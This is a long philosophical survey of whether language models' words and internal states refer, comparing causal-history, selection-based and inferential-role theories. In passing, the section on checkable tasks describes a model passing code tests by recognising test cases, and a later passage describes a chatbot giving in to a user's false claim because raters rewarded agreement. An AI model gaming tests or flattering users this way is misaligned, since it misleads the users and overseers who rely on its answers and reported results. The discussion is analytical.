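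Ordinary speakers also defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they rely on people who can. Perhaps "water" likewise refers to whatever chemists call water, and chemists don't call pure oxygen water. Ostertag replies that chemists also ask for a glass of water when it isn't pure H₂O. Even at work, chemists will accept ordinary water for a warm bath to heat a reaction, but will want something more specific for an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Other speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and a theory based only on history can't explain how they do that.

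Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference. He denies only that a word's history is enough on its own. His argument is persuasive, but it applies more to the start of the chain than to the end. If the people who introduced "water" meant it to name a kind of liquid, they had already excluded oxygen, and later speakers could inherit that exclusion without repeating it. Perhaps a model could too. But the first speakers' causal contact with water was also contact with oxygen, so it must have been their thoughts or customs that excluded oxygen.

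### Grammar instead of history

Green believes there is an easier way to show that models' words have their usual meanings. He borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of producing words as words of a certain language. Green holds that this requires only sensitivity to grammar. If he says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing that these are a Swahili noun and verb but not what they mean, his words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would mean nothing, because grammar didn't influence where it settled. Models have a sophisticated command of grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts.

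This argument covers words like "or" and "might", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at an example. It also doesn't depend on Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as people. Green finds that claim dubious, because a model builds vectors from statistics and can't see that a beach ball is red.

Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he claimed only that people design models to continue human uses of names, not that models work as people do. He adds that the causal theory doesn't require speakers to recognise what they refer to. He also denies that grammar is enough for a phatic act. Austin defined this as uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, which Koch takes to require an intention to speak the language. Someone who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" hasn't used the word. Koch also argues that if he made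 up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody he had never heard of happened to have that name, he clearly wouldn't have referred to that person, however good his grammar was.

The cough isn't a good counterexample, since grammar has no more influence on a cough than on dust. The made-up name is more of a problem. Green could correctly say that it has no usual meaning to keep, but his argument only covers when a string counts as a piece of English. It assumes that English connects "Peano" with Peano, which is the connection the causal theory is meant to explain. Chatbots make up names too, for instance when they cite articles that nobody wrote. If the supposed author has the same name as a real chemist in Ohio, the citation isn't about her unless some use of her name led to it, which follows from the causal theory but not from grammar alone.

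### The internalist objection

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy take the internalist view that meaning is explained by what happens in speakers' minds. They allow that causal histories may explain what names and some kind terms refer to, but they doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to anything outside people's minds. They also ask where a model would have to be for its "here" to refer to a place. More fundamentally, they hold that people, not words, refer to things. In their view, people understand one another because their mental models of the world overlap, not because they share a language that ties "Peano" to Peano.

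In one of their arguments, John and James are chasing each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences described the same event, it would be both skilful and not skilful, so they conclude that such words reflect how people think about the event. An externalist could reply that there are two chases, one by each man.

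They also ask whether it would be philosophically interesting if a model trained on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences became as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider the answer obvious. But the example fits Mandelkern and Linzen's theory rather well. On that theory, the first model's words would refer to nothing, because no speakers made the trails, while the second model's words could refer even if the two models had exactly the same weights.

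Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to check outputs against the facts. If "Peano taught in Bologna" were false only under some reader's interpretation, nobody could simply say that a chatbot's biography of Peano was wrong. They therefore propose that a text can be about electrons even if neither the text nor the model refers to them, as long as the same claims would be about electrons if a person made them. For someone checking the biography, this proposal has much the same result as inherited reference. The internalist must still explain why a person's claims are about electrons rather than something else.

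### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald compare the derived meaning of a model's output to that of a photocopy, which is meaningful even if the page blew into the machine by accident. But a photocopier, unlike a language model, never produces a new sentence, so they ask how a new sentence could get its meaning from old ones.

Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put those words together. Another program replaces the names in a sentence with other names. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", that sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure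 of its input. They argue that language models similarly preserve the intelligibility of their training text, so the models' new sentences can have derived meaning too.

New names are harder for a causal account to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, took part in the work of the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had called him that before, the model can't have copied the name's reference from its training text.

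Perhaps somebody else's intentions supply the reference, and they consider four groups of people.

- **Raters.** The people who rate answers during fine-tuning might align a model's words with human purposes. But a model without this training could probably do the task nearly as well.
- **Makers.** Their intentions might cover new names, as a thermometer maker's cover every reading on its scale. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to Robespierre.
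- **Users.** The person who typed the request might intend the new name to refer to whoever the answer describes. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **Readers.** Cappelen and Dever's theory lets an output mean what readers could learn from it. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" on the night before wet weather, people could learn from that as well, and the frogs still wouldn't be speaking English.

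An interpretationist can answer, as Lederman and Mahowald note, that the model itself has the necessary intentions. But a causal theorist can also allow for new names. Kripke let people introduce a name with a description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do this. "Committee of Public Safety" and the other old words in the description would keep the references they inherited, and "Marion Starlight" would refer to whoever fitted the description. But this description fits Saint-Just about as well as it fits his colleague Robespierre. Saint-Just published a satire on the monarchy, sat on the Committee, and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre.

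Evans's principle is more promising here. If the model printed those details because of what historians had written about Robespierre, he is their dominant source, and the name refers to him even if some of the details are wrong. To test this, one could stop the model just after it first prints "Marion Starlight", let it continue from that point a hundred times, and ask each time who she is. If it always answered "Robespierre", that would suggest something in the model already connected the name with him. If it answered "Robespierre" sixty times and "Danton" forty times, the name probably had no definite bearer when it first appeared.

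### What a chain excludes

These theories give different answers about a few of the rival interpretations that make meaning seem indeterminate, but they agree about most of them.

| Word | Usual reference | Rival | Does its causal history exclude the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris | Yes, because its uses go back to Madrid |
| "Peano", as Luke uses it | Peano | Gödel | Yes for Kripke, perhaps not for Evans |
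| "water" | H₂O | XYZ | Yes, because there was no XYZ here |
| "water" | H₂O | oxygen | No, because oxygen was always there too |
| "rabbit" | rabbits | undetached rabbit parts | No, because the parts were always there too |
| "plus" | addition | quaddition | No, because functions don't cause anything |

A causal theorist can therefore tell English from English*. But a causal chain can't make a word's reference more definite than it was at the start. The first people to use "rabbit" might have introduced it for a kind of animal, but that rules out rabbit parts only if "animal", or the thought it expressed, already excluded the parts of animals. Quine's rival translator would reinterpret "animal" as well. The history of "plus" runs through schoolbooks to the people who first used it for adding, but they did only finitely many sums and couldn't point to a function.

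A causal chain also needs something that makes it the same chain from one link to the next. Mandelkern and Linzen require a causal-historical chain of "the right kind", and Lederman and Mahowald require an "appropriate" causal connection. "Right" and "appropriate" needn't be normative here, since the right key for a lock is just the key that opens it. But defenders of a causal account still have to explain what makes a chain the right kind.

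Suppose a later use of a name continues an earlier one if the earlier use caused it and it would have been different if the earlier use had been different. A model's use of "Madrid" meets this condition, since the model would print "Madril" if people had called the Spanish capital that. The definition uses no normative terms, but it wrongly counts calling an aardvark "Napoleon" after the emperor as a continuation of the name's use for the emperor. The aardvark's owner chose the name because the emperor had it, and would have chosen a different one if the emperor had been called something else.

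Kripke excludes the case of someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" by requiring an intention to keep the same reference. This intention isn't a normative fact, but it is about reference, so it can't help explain reference in wholly non-semantic terms. Koch appeals instead to what people design models to do, and a design purpose need not involve any duty to use words in a certain way. But the purpose of continuing to use names as before leaves open what counts as continuing. If a model prints "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", Koch would presumably say that it has kept the reference of "Barcelona" and printed something false. One could also say that it used "Barcelona" for Madrid this time. The model's other sentences about Barcelona favour the first description, but only if its words have kept their references in most of those sentences.

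A causal chain can be described without normative terms. But the versions that avoid "ought" and still distinguish the emperor Napoleon from an aardvark named after him rely on intention, reference or purpose, which also need explaining. Adding that speakers ought to use a name as earlier speakers did wouldn't help, because Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret that norm too.

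## Selection accounts: what training shaped the model's states to do

A causal chain seems to need a purpose, or something like one, to settle whether "Napoleon" refers to the emperor or to an aardvark with the same name. Biologists describe purposes that nobody intended. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts today because the pumping kept their ancestors alive, while the thumping did nothing for them, so pumping is what a heart is for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "proper function" for the effect that explains why evolution, learning or copying preserved a thing.

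Teleosemantics explains meaning in terms of proper functions. It began in the mid-1980s with work by Millikan and David Papineau, and *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes its aim as showing how the states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. On this view, a state represents something when evolution or learning kept the state because it carried information about that thing or guided behaviour towards it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which evolution kept because they carried information about edges in front of the animal. These neurons also fire when people look at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing of notched discs in which people see a triangle whose sides nobody drew. Since there is no edge there, the neurons misrepresent, and this counts as a failure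 even if nobody ever judges it to be one.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at a passing fly because a state of its visual system triggers its tongue. It will also snap at a speck of dirt. That is a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food, so the frog's history fits all three descriptions of what the state represents.

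Selection can separate some properties that go together. Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. All the smallest balls are green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small and would still get there if painted red. If flies had stopped being nourishing, snapping at them would have stopped helping frogs, which favours saying that the frog's state represents food. But darkness and movement, unlike the balls' colour, belong in any explanation of how the state helped, because it responds to little else. Millikan prefers the description in terms of food, and Karen Neander prefers the one in terms of size, darkness and movement.

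Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call is true in the circumstances where the response would help the hearer survive. Following Millikan, the chapter distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, and holds that the consumer's behaviour determines the content. In a frog that snaps at flies, the consumer is whatever turns the signal into a snap and a swallow, which helps the frog only if it swallows food. This narrows the possible contents to ones such as "food", "fly" and "food that isn't poisonous", but the frog's history may contain too few cases where these differ to decide between them.

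### What predicting text selects for

For a single token, the quantity that pre-training reduces is $\ell = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. After each prediction, the training program changes every weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -\eta \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability it gives that token, and $\eta$ is a small step size. $y_i$ is 1 for the token the author wrote and 0 for all others. If the model gave "Spain" a probability of 0.6 and the author wrote "Spain", each weight moves in the direction that would have raised the score of "Spain", by an amount proportional to 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6.

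Gradient descent calculates which small change to the weights would have lowered the loss and makes it, rather than breeding a population of models and discarding the worst. It still supports the kind of explanation that selected-effects theories require. A pattern of activity persists because the weights behind it lowered the loss, and later steps would have weakened those weights if they had raised it. Supporters of these theories generally count this kind of learning alongside evolution. Some patterns in a model will be by-products, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps.

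The only term in the formula that depends on anything outside the model is $y_i$, which records what the author wrote. For example, many people have written that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average for his time. On those texts, the model does better by predicting the mistake than by tracking his actual height. A frog that snaps at whatever looks like food will starve in a pond full of floating seeds, whereas pre-training rewards a model for repeating its authors' mistakes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accordingly says that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce statistically probable continuations. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that the vectors of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which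 are facts about which words appear together.

Grindrod adds that a model could learn to continue texts in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. It would presumably do this well, so success at prediction doesn't require states that are about anything beyond words.

In the final version of their argument, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for what they call referential grounding. A state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They agree that predicting tokens is a model's "proximate" function, but they argue that it can serve an "ultimate" function that involves the world, just as a heart muscle contracts in order to pump. Because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are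 situations, a model that memorised sentences would need much more capacity than one that worked out the situation and predicted the sentences from that. Training for prediction should therefore favour the method that needs less capacity, where it is available.

The best evidence for selection accounts is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its vectors that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the vectors to flip a disc, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. So the board position helps explain why the model predicts well. But the list of moves fully determines the position, so "the board" and "a certain summary of the moves so far" are competing descriptions of what the states represent, like "fly" and "food". In one of the main versions of the experiment,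 a program generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so there was no physical board for the states to be about, only positions in an abstract game.

Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow its subject as strictly as the record of an Othello game does. A novel and an atlas may both mention Madrid, and a model has to predict the text of both.

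### Facts or raters' beliefs

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more direct argument from fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth. A common method then reduces

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]\right),$$

where $a$ is the answer that the judge preferred and $b$ is the other one. The model now gives them probabilities $p(a)$ and $p(b)$, and gave them $p_0(a)$ and $p_0(b)$ before this stage. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its earlier self. Reducing $\ell$ makes $a$ more probable relative to $b$.

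Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help the model give true answers persist through this training because they carry information about the facts. The facts then set the standard by which those states succeed or fail. A model that often makes things up can still meet the condition, since a state can have a function and perform it badly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* similarly distinguishes feedback from raters, which tends to remove inappropriate answers because of what is wrong with their meaning, from pre-training, which responds only to how probable the words are.

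*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees about what the feedback adds, concluding that fine-tuning turns a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their verdicts on answers. The formula gives this some support, because the only outside information the model receives is which answer the judge preferred. If the judges believe that bats are blind, training makes "Bats are blind" more probable. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

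Suppose a model learns from such judges and prints "Bats are blind". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the state that produced the sentence misrepresents bats. If the state is instead about human beliefs, it represents them accurately.

The argument that a model's states represent human beliefs is strong if a state always represents the nearest thing that training rewards. But by that rule, a schoolgirl who learns the capitals of Europe from a teacher, and gets marks for whatever the teacher believes, would have thoughts about her teacher's opinions and not about Madrid. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A critic can answer that the girl has dealt with streets and towns herself, and learned to think about cities before she had any lessons. This distinguishes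 her from a text-only model, but it doesn't explain why her particular thought is about Madrid rather than her teacher's opinions.

Facts cause raters' beliefs, those beliefs cause ratings, and the ratings change the model's weights. Someone who says that the resulting state represents the facts needs a reason to choose them over the beliefs or the ratings. One reason is that thousands of raters have different opinions, and a state that follows the facts can predict most of their ratings at once, especially if they look things up. But where the raters share a mistake, a state that follows their shared belief predicts their ratings better. Whether a state is best described as representing the facts or the raters' beliefs may vary by topic, and even on one topic the record of training could fit both descriptions.

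Rewarding true answers also can't fix what each word refers to, since raters who spoke English* would reward the same strings. To tie "Madrid" to one city, Coelho Mollo and Millière need their informational condition, which depends on the same histories of use that causal theorists rely on.

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière call worries about the determinacy of content misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, observes that some recent accounts of neural representation avoid such worries by being pragmatic or antirealist about content but realist about the patterns of activity that carry it. A researcher explaining a model's false statements might say that its states represent facts, while one explaining why it flatters people might say that they represent raters' beliefs. Both could be doing good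 science, but if content is only what suits an explanation, it is indeterminate. Someone who wants content to be an objective fact can't dismiss the problem this way.

A model's usefulness doesn't settle whether its states are directed at the world either. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having such states.

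### Checkable tasks and tools

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts, and each attempt $a$ changes the weights by roughly

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial w},$$

where $r$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and $\bar r$ is the average for the group. This is closer to natural selection than pre-training is, because the model produces variants and training makes the successful ones more common.

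Whether code runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, so it is harder to argue that training on code tests selects only for tracking human beliefs. But people write the tests, and a model can sometimes pass them with code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. A state that helps the model do this earns the same reward as one that helps it solve the problem. The state's function may therefore be to track whether code passes the tests, which matches whether the code is correct only when the tests are good.

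Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model a tool or a body adds nothing by itself. In SayCan, a language model splits spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. In a later post, they discuss more recent robot models that are trained on images, instructions and movements together, so that some of the models' states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Similarly, a chatbot gains no new functions merely from having access to a search engine, but it might if its training depended on whether it booked the right train.

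When a robot reaches for a cup, it succeeds if the cup leaves the table, whatever raters or anyone else believes. But whenever it lifts a cup, it also lifts all the undetached parts of the cup, so its success doesn't settle which of the two its states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents, because its training rewards features that people have no reason to pick out. Such a state could have a definite content that "Madrid" translates only roughly.

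Systems that combine a model with memory and tools also raise the question of what has the content. It could be the base model, a planning component or the whole system while it runs, and each may have a different history.

### Sentences that continue a practice

Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could give a model's states their content. Models were already impressive before fine-tuning, and he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should give them meaning they had lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content. Their reply seems right, and fine-tuning has also become much less marginal since Grindrod wrote.

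Grindrod's own proposal draws on theories of language rather than theories of mind, because models produce sentences. One of these is Gareth Evans's later theory, from 1982, which distinguishes people who deal with a name's bearer directly, and can add new information about it, from "consumers", who only take up information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", but we can still use the name to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks a model is a consumer too, since it has stored information with each name and can rephrase or expand it on request.

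Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, mainly to settle which of several bearers a name refers to. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that later events can settle the reference instead. For example, if a chatbot's user replies to a summary about "Muhammad" by asking what he charges to fix a tap, that could make the name refer to the plumber called Muhammad. Later events could not settle the reference in this way if nobody followed up on the summary.

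The other theory is Millikan's, which explains a word's function much as biologists explain a heart's, by the effect that has kept it being reproduced. People keep saying "Madrid" and responding to it because this has helped them exchange information about one city, so that is the word's proper function. Statements have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, since people would stop believing statements if they never turned out to be true. Grindrod applies the theory to language models by treating the words in their output as further copies, which get their functions from the human practice they continue, even if nothing inside the model represents Madrid.

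Functions help to explain why an aardvark called Napoleon doesn't continue the emperor's name. If the name stays in use, it will be because it helps people talk about the aardvark. The first time it is used, though, it has no such history, and only the owner's intention seems to make it refer to the aardvark. Parrots raise another problem. Grindrod says that a parrot that has learned to make the sounds of a sentence about Nero hasn't used the sentence meaningfully, but the parrot, like a model, copied those sounds from speakers. He could reply that the parrot copies only a noise, whereas a model has picked up words and ways of combining them, and so can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

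The frog's problem returns for communities, since the hunters and cooks who found "rabbit" useful always got undetached rabbit parts as well.

### Functions that designers give

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler uses Millikan's term "proper function" for a different purpose. He holds that a language model has a proper function because its designers intended it to produce true sentences in answer to questions. He compares its output to messages from a bank where he and his son, also called Samuel, share an email account. He says a message to "Samuel" is about one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the programmers and staff, together with the form Wheeler filled in, are enough to determine which one it is about.

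Wheeler rejects Koch's view that names reach a model through chains of speakers. He says training uses posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence because the program mostly repeats published descriptions. The comparison with counting also proves little, because a count of "and" contains no names. A model prints "Kant" because people wrote about Kant, and that connection is causal even though it is statistical.

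The bank's form connects "Samuel" with a particular customer, but no designer made a similar connection for "Madrid" in a language model. Wheeler accepts that the outputs' meaning depends on people having written the training text intentionally, so the designers' wish can't fully explain that meaning.

Intended and selected functions can also conflict. Suppose a company wants a truthful chatbot, but its raters reward answers that agree with them. If a user insists that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and the chatbot gives in, it does what training selected for but not what the company wanted. Wheeler can call this a malfunction, but someone who relies only on the history of selection may have to call it a success. That history would at least explain why the chatbot keeps giving in.

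### Failure without fault

A function can supply a kind of correctness without implying that anyone ought to do anything. Calling a heart defective means that it doesn't do what explains why hearts exist. Saying that a heart is "supposed to" pump likewise describes its function, though it can sound like an obligation. No one would blame a heart for stopping, or the frog for eating dirt. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of "descriptive normativity", an expression they take from Neander, because representations can succeed or fail.

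This gives teleosemantics an answer to Kripke, who denied that malfunction is a physical property of a device. Its supporters can agree that inspecting the device wouldn't reveal a malfunction, and look to the device's past instead. They must then accept that a machine without a past can't malfunction. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. If chance produced an exact copy of a trained model, they say, its states would represent nothing, and there would be no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a little fine-tuning would begin to change that. They also consider a model that is only pre-trained but, by coincidence, ends up with the weights of a fully trained chatbot. It would have only whatever content its pre-training could supply.

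Normative facts might still play a role where selection history doesn't settle a state's content. If "food" is right and "fly" is wrong because "food" gives the better explanation, something has to make that explanation better. On a pragmatic view, this may depend on what investigators have reason to want. That would be a normative fact about inquiry rather than about the use of words.

Selection accounts don't need normative facts to explain how raters' guidelines shape a model. The guidelines tell people which answers they ought to prefer, but they affect the weights only through what raters actually do. Foolish or malicious guidelines would give the model's states functions in the same way.

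### Whether training selects for plus

Selection accounts explain mistakes better than dispositional accounts do. A complete table of a model's output probabilities doesn't show that "68 + 57 = 115" is an error. But if training kept the model's adding mechanism because its answers matched a key of correct sums, then answering 115 is a failure to do what the mechanism is for, even if the model gives that answer every time. Pre-training on text would set a less clear standard for errors, because it rewards a model for continuing a bad pupil's homework with another wrong sum.

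Numbers beyond the training data are harder for selection accounts to handle. If the sceptic sets the limit in the definition of quus higher than any number the model trained on, every answer that helped to preserve the mechanism was both a sum and a quum.

Millikan replied to Kripke in 1990 with the example of male hoverflies, which chase females by turning at an angle that depends on how the female is moving. She argued that one rule governs a fly's turn even at an angle no ancestor ever met, because conforming to that rule explains how earlier flies caught their mates. A rule that matched it in all past cases but differed at new angles would contain a clause that explained nothing. Similarly, the instruction to answer 5 for enormous numbers plays no part in explaining why training kept an adding mechanism.

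This is a good reason to reject quus as a description of what training selected for. But the sums of enormous numbers played no part in the selection either. "It gave the sums of the numbers that came up" explains the mechanism's survival just as well, and doesn't cover larger numbers. To reach addition, Millikan has to hold that the more general rule explains this survival better, which looks like the appeal to simplicity that Kripke's sceptic has already questioned.

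For a model, the narrower description is a serious alternative. Suppose a model adds on a dial with 200 marks and has trained only on numbers below 100. All its answers in training were correct, so there were no errors for training to correct. When it prints 100 for 150 + 150, it is malfunctioning if the mechanism is for adding, but working normally if the mechanism is for adding on a dial of that size. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training. Further training on larger sums would rule out this dial, but the same problem would arise with a larger one.

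## Role accounts: meaning from relations among words and states

According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning depends on how a speaker or system uses it now, above all on the inferences that connect it with other words, whereas causal and selection accounts trace meaning to the past. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to argue that models already have some of what makes human words meaningful.

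One of their examples is "postage stamp". A typical stamp is a small piece of printed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for enormous parcels. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possible stamps. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

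Piantadosi and Hill answer Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words. It might use "coconut" in all the right sentences and still be unable to pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, but they deny that it lacks all meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although nobody can point to what they refer to. In their view, reference is one optional part of a word's role, and learning more about a thing enriches the role, as chemistry enriched the role of "water".

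On this account, a model that assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters has acquired part of the role of "stamp". A model can learn such roles from text because human thought produced the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, because the role consists of relations among the model's internal states. If so, the arguments that Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw from the tokeniser and from next-token prediction are irrelevant.

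In a 2022 survey mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The rules for "and"

Logical words are the best case for the theory, since "and" doesn't refer to any object. Many role theorists hold that its meaning consists of an introduction rule, on the left, and an elimination rule, which has two forms:

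$$\frac{A \qquad B}{A \text{ and } B} \qquad\qquad \frac{A \text{ and } B}{A} \qquad \frac{A \text{ and } B}{B}$$

Someone who accepts "Madrid is in Spain" and "Lisbon is in Portugal" may infer the sentence that joins them with "and", and may infer either part from the joined sentence. If a model reliably follows this pattern, it means the same thing by "and" as people do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that models follow the rules for "and", but object that $A$ and $B$ in those rules are only placeholders. An AND-gate, a circuit component that in its usual form gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, has the same structure as the rules. A panel of lights could have that structure too. They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if what fills the placeholders has propositional content, which can be true or false. They think they have already shown that a model's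 sentences have no such content.

That last step relies on their argument about intentions, and a role theorist won't accept it because she thinks whole sentences also get their content from their roles. But the gate does show that nobody can specify the role of "and" on its own. The gate's inputs needn't have any other role, whereas the sentences a model joins with "and" also bear on thousands of other sentences, and the role theorist has to rely on those connections.

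### Exchanging 0 and 1

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the 1 and 0 in the gate's table could stand for any two states. One can also swap the 1 and 0, as with the small network that computed XOR.

| Inputs | Output | Inputs after the exchange | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two columns on the right are the table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The same circuit is an AND-gate if high voltage stands for 1 and an OR-gate if low voltage does.

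Piantadosi and Hill propose a way that a network could acquire "and". They say that a symbol means conjunction only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way, and that training could lead a network's states to reproduce those combinations. Logicians call this Church encoding. But states that reproduce how AND combines with TRUE and FALSE also reproduce how OR combines with FALSE and TRUE, respectively.

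The exchange also works for sentences. Suppose someone reinterprets "Madrid is in Spain" to mean that Madrid is not in Spain, does the same to every other simple sentence, and exchanges the meanings of "and" and "or". "Madrid is in Spain and Lisbon is in Portugal" then means that Madrid is not in Spain or Lisbon is not in Portugal. Every sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" now means the negation of what it did before. The same inferences still link the same strings, but they now lead from falsehoods to falsehoods.

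A role theorist can rule this out by requiring inferences to preserve truth. This requirement is reasonable, but it is a claim about what inference is for, and it doesn't follow from the pattern of inferences.

### What the rules leave open

Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that even with that requirement, the usual rules don't settle the meaning of every logical word. He considered all the assignments of truth and falsity to sentences under which no valid argument has true premises and a false conclusion. Every such assignment gives "and" its ordinary truth table, because the introduction rule makes "A and B" true when both parts are true, and the elimination rule prevents it from being true when either part is false.

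The inference rules do less to fix the meanings of "or" and "not". One assignment makes every logical truth true and every other sentence false. It respects the rules, since anything that follows from logical truths is itself a logical truth. It makes "Madrid is in Spain or Madrid is not in Spain" true, because the whole sentence is a logical truth, but it makes both halves false, because neither is a logical truth. Under this assignment, an "or" sentence can be true when both its parts are false, and a sentence and its denial can be false together. Another assignment that respects the rules makes every sentence true, including each sentence's denial.

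The standard repair, which Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt developed, adds rules for rejecting sentences. It is correct to accept a true sentence and to reject a false one.

- Someone who accepts A must reject "not A", and someone who rejects A must accept "not A".
- Someone who rejects A and rejects B must reject "A or B".

Carnap's odd assignments violate these rules, and "or" and "not" get their ordinary tables back.

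To apply the repair to a model, we need something the model does that counts as rejection. Assigning a sentence a low probability doesn't count, because most true sentences are improbable continuations of most texts. Printing "That is false" comes closer, but that is another sentence with its own inferential role, and the repair requires rejection to be a different act from accepting a denial. Perhaps a model rejects a sentence when it avoids relying on it in later reasoning. Even then, swapping acceptance with rejection and truth with falsehood would turn the role of "and" into that of "or". So the role theorist needs some fact that makes one of the two acts acceptance.

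### Spoons in a drawer

Role theorists hope that the size of the network will help determine what words like "Madrid" refer to. "Madrid" is connected with "Spain", "Lisbon", "city" and thousands of other words, and perhaps only one thing in the world occupies the matching place among countries and cities.

The mathematician Max Newman objected to this kind of idea in 1928. Bertrand Russell had suggested that all we know of the world beyond our perceptions is its structure. Newman replied that any collection of things with enough members has any structure you like.

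To see why, take six words and the relation $R$ that pairs "Madrid" with "Spain", "Paris" with "France" and "Lisbon" with "Portugal". Take six teaspoons from a drawer and let $f$ match each word with a different spoon. Now define a relation among the spoons:

$$S = \{\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle : \langle a, b\rangle \in R\}.$$

If each word is paired with a different spoon, and $S$ relates two spoons exactly when $R$ relates their words, then the spoons under $S$ have the same structure as the words under $R$. The same method works for 100,000 words and 100,000 grains of sand, with any number of relations among the words. The claim that a model's words share a structure with the world therefore implies little more than that the world contains enough things. The permutation argument uses the same construction, with the usual referents instead of spoons.

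### Which relations count

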